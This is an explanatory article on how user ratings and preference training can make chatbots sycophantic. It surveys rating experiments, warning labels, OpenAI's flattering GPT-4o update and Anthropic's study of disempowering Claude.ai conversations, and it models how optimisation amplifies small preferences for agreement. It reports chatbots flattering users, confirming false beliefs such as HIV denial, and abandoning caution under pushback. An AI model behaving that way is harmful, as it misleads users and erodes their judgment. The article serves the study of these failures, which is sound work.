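- Neutral: neither supports nor opposes it.
- Affirmative: supports it politely and to a limited extent.
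- Sycophantic: takes the user's side, with strong approval and praise.
- Hyper-sycophantic: endorses the user's view completely, with lavish flattery.

In one questionnaire, 501 people read about personal conflicts, and in another, 502 read about conflicts at work. They rated each reply to these conflicts from 1 to 7 on trust, competence, warmth and how sycophantic it seemed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, helped write the conflicts and the replies.

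Trust and perceived competence rose from the critical replies to the neutral or affirmative ones, then dropped at the two sycophantic levels. The drop was clearest for conflicts at work and disagreements about tasks. Warmth usually peaked at the affirmative level. But when the conflict was about a personal relationship, the most extreme flattery made the reply seem warmer again, perhaps because people wanted someone on their side.

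This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' experiments, in which people rated approving advice higher, because the approving replies there were much closer to ordinary chatbot answers than to lavish flattery. Together, the results suggest that people prefer some support to criticism but give lower ratings to replies that seem too eager to please.

Yu and Rau changed tone along with the degree of validation, so the gushing style could have caused the drop. Participants also read about other people's conflicts instead of discussing their own, and flattery may be easier to spot when it is addressed to someone else.

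Source inference can explain the drop if people start to suspect flattery. In the earlier calculation, a useless chatbot agreed half the time. Suppose that bad chatbots are flatterers that always agree. For a person who is 90% sure, the figures are now:

chance that it is good, if it agrees = 0.82 / (0.82 + 1.00) ≈ 45%

chance that it is good, if it disagrees = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.00) = 100%

Agreement now slightly lowers the person's opinion of the chatbot, and a single disagreement proves that it isn't a flatterer. In general, agreement raises the person's opinion only if they think bad chatbots agree less often than good ones, which agree 82% of the time. Lavish praise could make the person suspect flattery, while plain agreement in a professional tone might not.

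### Warning people about flattery

If people rate agreement highly because they don't suspect flattery, a warning should lower their ratings. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that always treated their behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some people saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first said only that the chatbot was AI. The second added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong. The third also mentioned harm to people's relationships and well-being.

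The basic label had no detectable effect. The effects of the other two, in standard deviations compared with no label, were:

| Outcome | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Performance trust | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Intention to return | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
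| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The effects on trust, objectivity and intention to return are statistically clear, but those in the last two rows are not. The stronger warning also lowered the rated quality of the answers by 0.14 standard deviations. With a difference that size, a random person who saw no label would rate the answers higher than a random person who saw the warning about 54% of the time. In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, the approving chatbot had an advantage of 0.33 standard deviations over the disapproving one, so the warning offset perhaps two-fifths of it.

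Ibrahim and colleagues concluded that labels change how people see a flattering chatbot but not how much it influences them, though the evidence for the second claim is weaker. Before the experiment, they decided to treat an effect as practically absent only if the 95% interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. For people's belief that they were in the right, the intervals for the two warnings about agreement include improvements as large as 0.19 and 0.20. The estimated effects on this belief (−0.08 and −0.09) are also close to those on perceived objectivity (−0.11), so the warnings may have slightly reduced both.

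Neither warning reliably changed how much people felt understood, validated and cared for. Someone can accept that a chatbot would agree with anyone and still enjoy its agreement. Source inference does not easily explain this, because it concerns only what people infer about a source's quality from its agreement.

In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, where the chatbot told people they were wrong, a stronger warning about partisan bias had a clearer effect, reducing persuasion by 28%. Motivated reasoning would explain the contrast, since people who want to reject an answer will readily use a warning as an excuse, while people who like the answer have no reason to. But the experiments also differed in topic, wording and outcome. Testing this explanation would require giving the same warning to people the chatbot had contradicted and people it had agreed with.

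### Checking the answer

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, news sources slant their reports less towards readers' beliefs when readers get independent evidence of the truth. The knuckle-cracking example shows why such evidence also matters to ratings. Suppose the man looks up his claim in a reference work that is right 90% of the time, and it contradicts him. His confidence falls from 90% to 50%, so he no longer has a reason to rate an answer higher for agreeing with his claim.

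If a reference work that is right 99% of the time contradicted him, his confidence in his belief would fall to about 8%. He would then put the chance that a chatbot was good at 25% if it had agreed with him and about 62% if it had corrected him. He would therefore rate the accurate chatbot higher, even though he started out confident in a false belief.

However, checking an answer can affect its rating only if the person checks before rating. Someone who rates the chatbot as soon as they read its answer will mark it down for correcting their belief, even if they later look up the claim and learn that the chatbot was right. The crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF and the misconception test rated answers with little or no checking.

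The closest experimental evidence on factual flattery is *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), in which 100 people did a task with the help of a language model. For some of them, the model gave false answers that matched their presumed beliefs. The study measured how often people acted on the model's answers and how much they said they trusted it. Those who received the false answers showed trust in the model in 58% of cases, and their stated trust fell over the course of the task, while it rose among the other participants. Flattery can evidently lower trust when it produces wrong answers, although the model's errors may have mattered more than its agreement.

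Expertise should help when it lets people recognise a wrong answer. In Sharma and colleagues' test of misconceptions, onlookers chose corrections less reliably when the claims were harder. Less knowledgeable users may be particularly vulnerable. Yu and Rau cite research in which sycophantic chatbots misled novices on problem-solving tasks, and the novices often did not clearly notice the excessive agreement.

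General knowledge of a subject is less reliable protection. It can make people more confident, which widens the gap under source inference, and it gives them more arguments against an answer they dislike. Even the scientists in Koehler's study favoured research that agreed with them. Kunda's review suggests that wanting to be accurate reduces a bias only when people know a better way to reason and can use it. An expert who can check a particular claim will therefore probably give more accurate ratings than one who relies on a strong opinion about the subject.

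## How ratings from chat products carry the effect

An expert who checks a claim can rate an answer accurately, but most ratings in a chat product come from ordinary users, few of whom are likely to look anything up first. These users also wrote the message being answered, so they often hold the belief at issue. They usually rate only one answer, if they rate it at all.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia conjecture that ratings favour agreement most when the person who wrote the message also judges the answers, because a user who states a misconception almost certainly believes it, while a stranger may not. They did not test this, and the preference datasets HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment can't settle it because their raters mostly wrote the messages themselves. A direct test would have users and strangers rate the same answers.

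### Who clicks

On Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, a user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down also shares the full conversation with the company anonymously. Anthropic warns that these users may not be typical. People are more likely to click when a conversation is notably helpful or bad, so the ratings probably include too many of both kinds.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can distort a preference for agreement. Suppose 1,000 users with a false belief receive an answer that agrees with them, and 600 of them like it. Another 1,000 receive a correction, and 500 like it. Agreement therefore has a true lead of 10 points, but the company sees only the clicks:

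| Who clicks (invented figures) | Agreeing answer, up / down | Correction, up / down | Thumbs-up rates | Apparent lead for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of all users | 60 / 40 | 50 / 50 | 60% and 50% | +10 points |
| 20% of users who dislike the correction, 10% of everyone else | 60 / 40 | 50 / 100 | 60% and 33% | +27 points |
| 5% of users who dislike the correction, 10% of everyone else | 60 / 40 | 50 / 25 | 60% and 67% | −7 points |

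The users have the same opinions in every row. If those who resent a correction click to complain, the preference for agreement looks almost three times as large as it is. If they close the window instead, the correction appears to be the more popular answer. In general:

odds of a thumbs-up among clicks = odds that a user likes the answer × (click rate of users who like it / click rate of users who dislike it)

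The company observes only the left side. It can still compare two kinds of answer fairly if the ratio of click rates is the same for both, but it can't tell from the clicks whether this is true. Asking a random sample of users for a rating would help if most of them respond.

Users who dislike being corrected may also leave the product, so later ratings won't include them. A company that counts return visits would notice their absence, but that measure may also favour agreement, because people in the experiments on personal disputes were more eager to return to a chatbot that had approved of them.

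### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users. The company finished the release on a Friday. By Sunday it had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It also confirmed that it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to shape its models' behaviour.

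A fuller account followed on 2 May, in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added another signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and changed how the model used memory and newer information. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the shift.

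User reactions also influenced the decision to release the model. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers, and how much they used it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks and went with the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision. A model trained on ratings that favour agreement should also do well in a trial that counts those ratings, so such a trial is a poor way to detect sycophancy.

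OpenAI's explanation was an "early assessment" and leaves the role of the ratings uncertain, because the company had changed several things at once and published no comparison of the update with and without the new signal. It also reported no measurements on factual claims. The behaviour it described was mostly emotional, such as validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions, and a user can enjoy these without believing anything false. The episode is good evidence that favourable ratings can lead a company to release a sycophantic model, but much weaker evidence that users reward a chatbot for confirming their factual mistakes.

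OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This extra weight should help where people tire of flattery or regret following bad advice, but it will help less where users never discover that their beliefs are false.

### Approval in real conversations

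Anthropic's researchers later looked at which conversations its users approve of. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, sampled more than 500,000 conversations that Claude.ai users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Mrinank Sharma, the lead researcher, had also led the 2023 work on misconceptions. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, labelled each conversation for three kinds of "disempowerment potential":

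- Reality distortion: the chatbot could lead the user to believe something false, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory.
- Value judgment distortion: the user hands moral judgments to the chatbot, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion: the user hands over personal decisions, for example by having the chatbot script messages to a romantic interest.

Reality distortion is the category closest to agreement with false claims. The researchers called it moderate when the chatbot validated a questionable belief or left a misperception unchallenged, and severe when it confirmed a delusion or made up information. They studied how it happens using a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, which included both rated and unrated conversations. The most common mechanism was sycophantic validation of what the user already believed, while fabrication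 was rare. In one group of conversations, the chatbot endorsed false medical claims, including HIV denial, and dropped its initial caution after the user objected.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion than to rated conversations in general. The same pattern appeared across all topics, so it doesn't arise simply because people rate personal conversations more generously than requests for help with code.

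They also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Approval fell below the average when users appeared to have acted against their own values or adopted moral judgments that weren't theirs, but stayed above it when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Source inference would predict this, since someone who still believes the falsehood will consider the chatbot accurate and has no reason to complain.

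However, part of the contrast comes from how the researchers identified these cases. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which satisfied people make. Signs of a harmful action included regret, such as "it wasn't me". The researchers were therefore partly sorting users by how they felt about the conversation, and that alone would make the ratings differ.

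The higher approval for reality distortion potential doesn't have this problem, because the label doesn't depend on how the user reacts. But the ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a chatbot that corrected them. The severe cases often lasted 30 or more exchanges, and users who disliked the answers would probably have left earlier. The distortion was most often about what other people think or feel. A transcript can't show whether a user's boss really hates them, so some of the beliefs the chatbot validated may have been true.

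The labels are also approximate. More than 95% of Claude's labels were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). An error of one level can therefore put a conversation on the wrong side of the line between mild and moderate, which the analysis of ratings depends on.

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations in the December sample, too few to change a product's average rating much. The higher approval could still affect training, because a model can learn to treat users who seek confirmation of a strange belief differently from other users.

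The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose during the year, although it stayed below 10%. Sharma, McCain and colleagues could not identify the cause. Newer models may have made fewer basic errors, in which case fewer users would have clicked to complain about them, and the worrying conversations would have become a larger share of those rated. The ratings would then have changed because different people were clicking, even if users' preferences had stayed the same.

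### When a small preference grows

In the preference datasets, people chose the more agreeable answer only slightly more often, but training can enlarge that preference. Developers can use a preference model's scores for reinforcement learning or for best-of-N selection, in which the assistant writes N answers and the user receives the highest-scoring one.

Shapira and colleagues analyse an idealised form of reinforcement learning that balances higher scores against staying close to the original model. It changes the chance of each answer as follows:

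new chance of an answer ∝ old chance × e^(β × score)

Here β measures how strongly training pursues the score. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time before training. To keep the example simple, suppose also that all agreeing answers have one score and all corrections another, with a gap of 0.24 between them. In the 2023 regression, that gap corresponds to winning 56% of choices. After training, the model would agree this often:

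| Strength of training | Agreeing answers score 0.24 higher | Corrections score 0.24 higher |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 16% |
| β = 5 | 45% | 7% |
| β = 10 | 73% | 2% |

A gap in scores that hardly affects a single choice can therefore determine most of what the model does after strong training. But whether the model becomes more or less sycophantic depends on the total score, which also includes any credit a correction gets for accuracy. If raters value accuracy more than agreement, training on their choices can make a model less sycophantic even though they have some preference for agreement.

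Real answers of the same kind have different scores. For any one message containing a false claim, the general result is:

change in the rate of agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

- p is the share of the original model's answers that agree with the false claim.
- m₁ is the average of e^(β × score) among the agreeing answers.
- m₀ is the same average among the answers that don't agree.
- Z is the same average among all the answers.

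Training increases agreement exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If the original model almost never agrees with the claim, p is close to zero and training has little agreement to amplify.

The exponential gives the highest scores extra weight, so a few very persuasive falsehoods can matter more than many poor ones. For example, suppose half of a model's answers agree with a false claim and the other half correct it. Every correction scores 1, while 90% of the agreeing answers score 0 and 10% score 3. Corrections score higher on average (1 versus 0.3), and weak training (β = 0.5) reduces agreement from 50% to 45%. Stronger training increases agreement, to 52% at β = 1 and 85% at β = 2, because the model learns to produce the persuasive falsehoods. A developer who sees sycophancy fall early in training therefore cannot assume that it will keep falling.

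According to Shapira and colleagues, under ideal conditions, including unlimited data, agreeing answers to a false claim get a higher average score than corrections exactly when raters prefer them. They measure this preference by taking pairs in which one answer agrees and the other corrects, then averaging the log-odds that people choose the agreeing answer. A very strong preference for the correction in one pair can therefore cancel slight preferences for agreement in several others. So a win rate of about 60% for agreement, like the one among Americans who made false claims in Community Alignment, doesn't prove that training would increase sycophancy.

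### What optimisation did in practice

The researchers then tested publicly available preference models on factual questions where a user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The corrections had the higher average score on most questions, but the endorsements scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of them.

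Using best-of-N selection to pick from more answers made the result more sycophantic on questions where endorsements scored higher, and more truthful on the others. A company that looked only at the average could miss the increase in sycophancy. The scores don't show whether the problem began with people's choices, because a preference model that learned those choices badly can favour a false answer even if people would have chosen the correction.

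The earlier experiments by Sharma and colleagues in 2023 also had mixed results. They took up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful and let the preference model used for Claude 2 choose the best. They measured three forms of sycophancy:

- Feedback sycophancy: giving an argument more praise when the user says they like it.
- Answer sycophancy: changing answers to factual questions to fit what the user suggests.
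- Mimicry sycophancy: repeating a user's mistake, such as discussing a John Donne poem as Sylvia Plath's, even though the model can name the right poet when asked.

Selecting answers with the preference model reduced answer and mimicry sycophancy. However, feedback and mimicry sycophancy increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, even though it used the same preference model. The two tests started from different models and used different prompts, and either difference could change which answers were available for the preference model to reward.

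In the test on misconceptions, selecting answers with the preference model also reduced sycophancy overall, but on the hardest claims the model still picked far more falsehoods than a perfect judge would have.

A newer preference model at Anthropic seems to have been close to neutral toward disempowering replies. Sharma, McCain and colleagues wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit replies that distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate 32 replies to each. Selecting replies with the preference model, which was trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, did not change the rate of disempowering replies much. The thumbs ratings alone would have suggested a stronger preference for such replies.

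That test covers much more than agreement with false beliefs. In one example, an overwhelmed user who hasn't eaten all day asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". The preference model gave a much higher score to a reply that firmly told the user to eat and then work than to one that gave similar advice but left the decision to the user. Many people would consider the firm reply more helpful, and it confirms no false belief. The result for factual claims alone could therefore differ from the average.

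If developers find that their scores do favour agreement with false claims, they can subtract a penalty from the scores of those answers. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing agreement on a given message:

penalty = (1 / β) × ln(m₁ / m₀), or zero if m₁ is not larger than m₀

In the example with a few persuasive falsehoods, a penalty of about 0.86 points at β = 2 would keep agreement at 50%. This penalty was not tested in training. To apply it, a developer must know which claims are false and reliably detect answers that agree with them, including answers that only leave them unchallenged. A model trained against an imperfect detector may also learn to agree in ways the detector misses.
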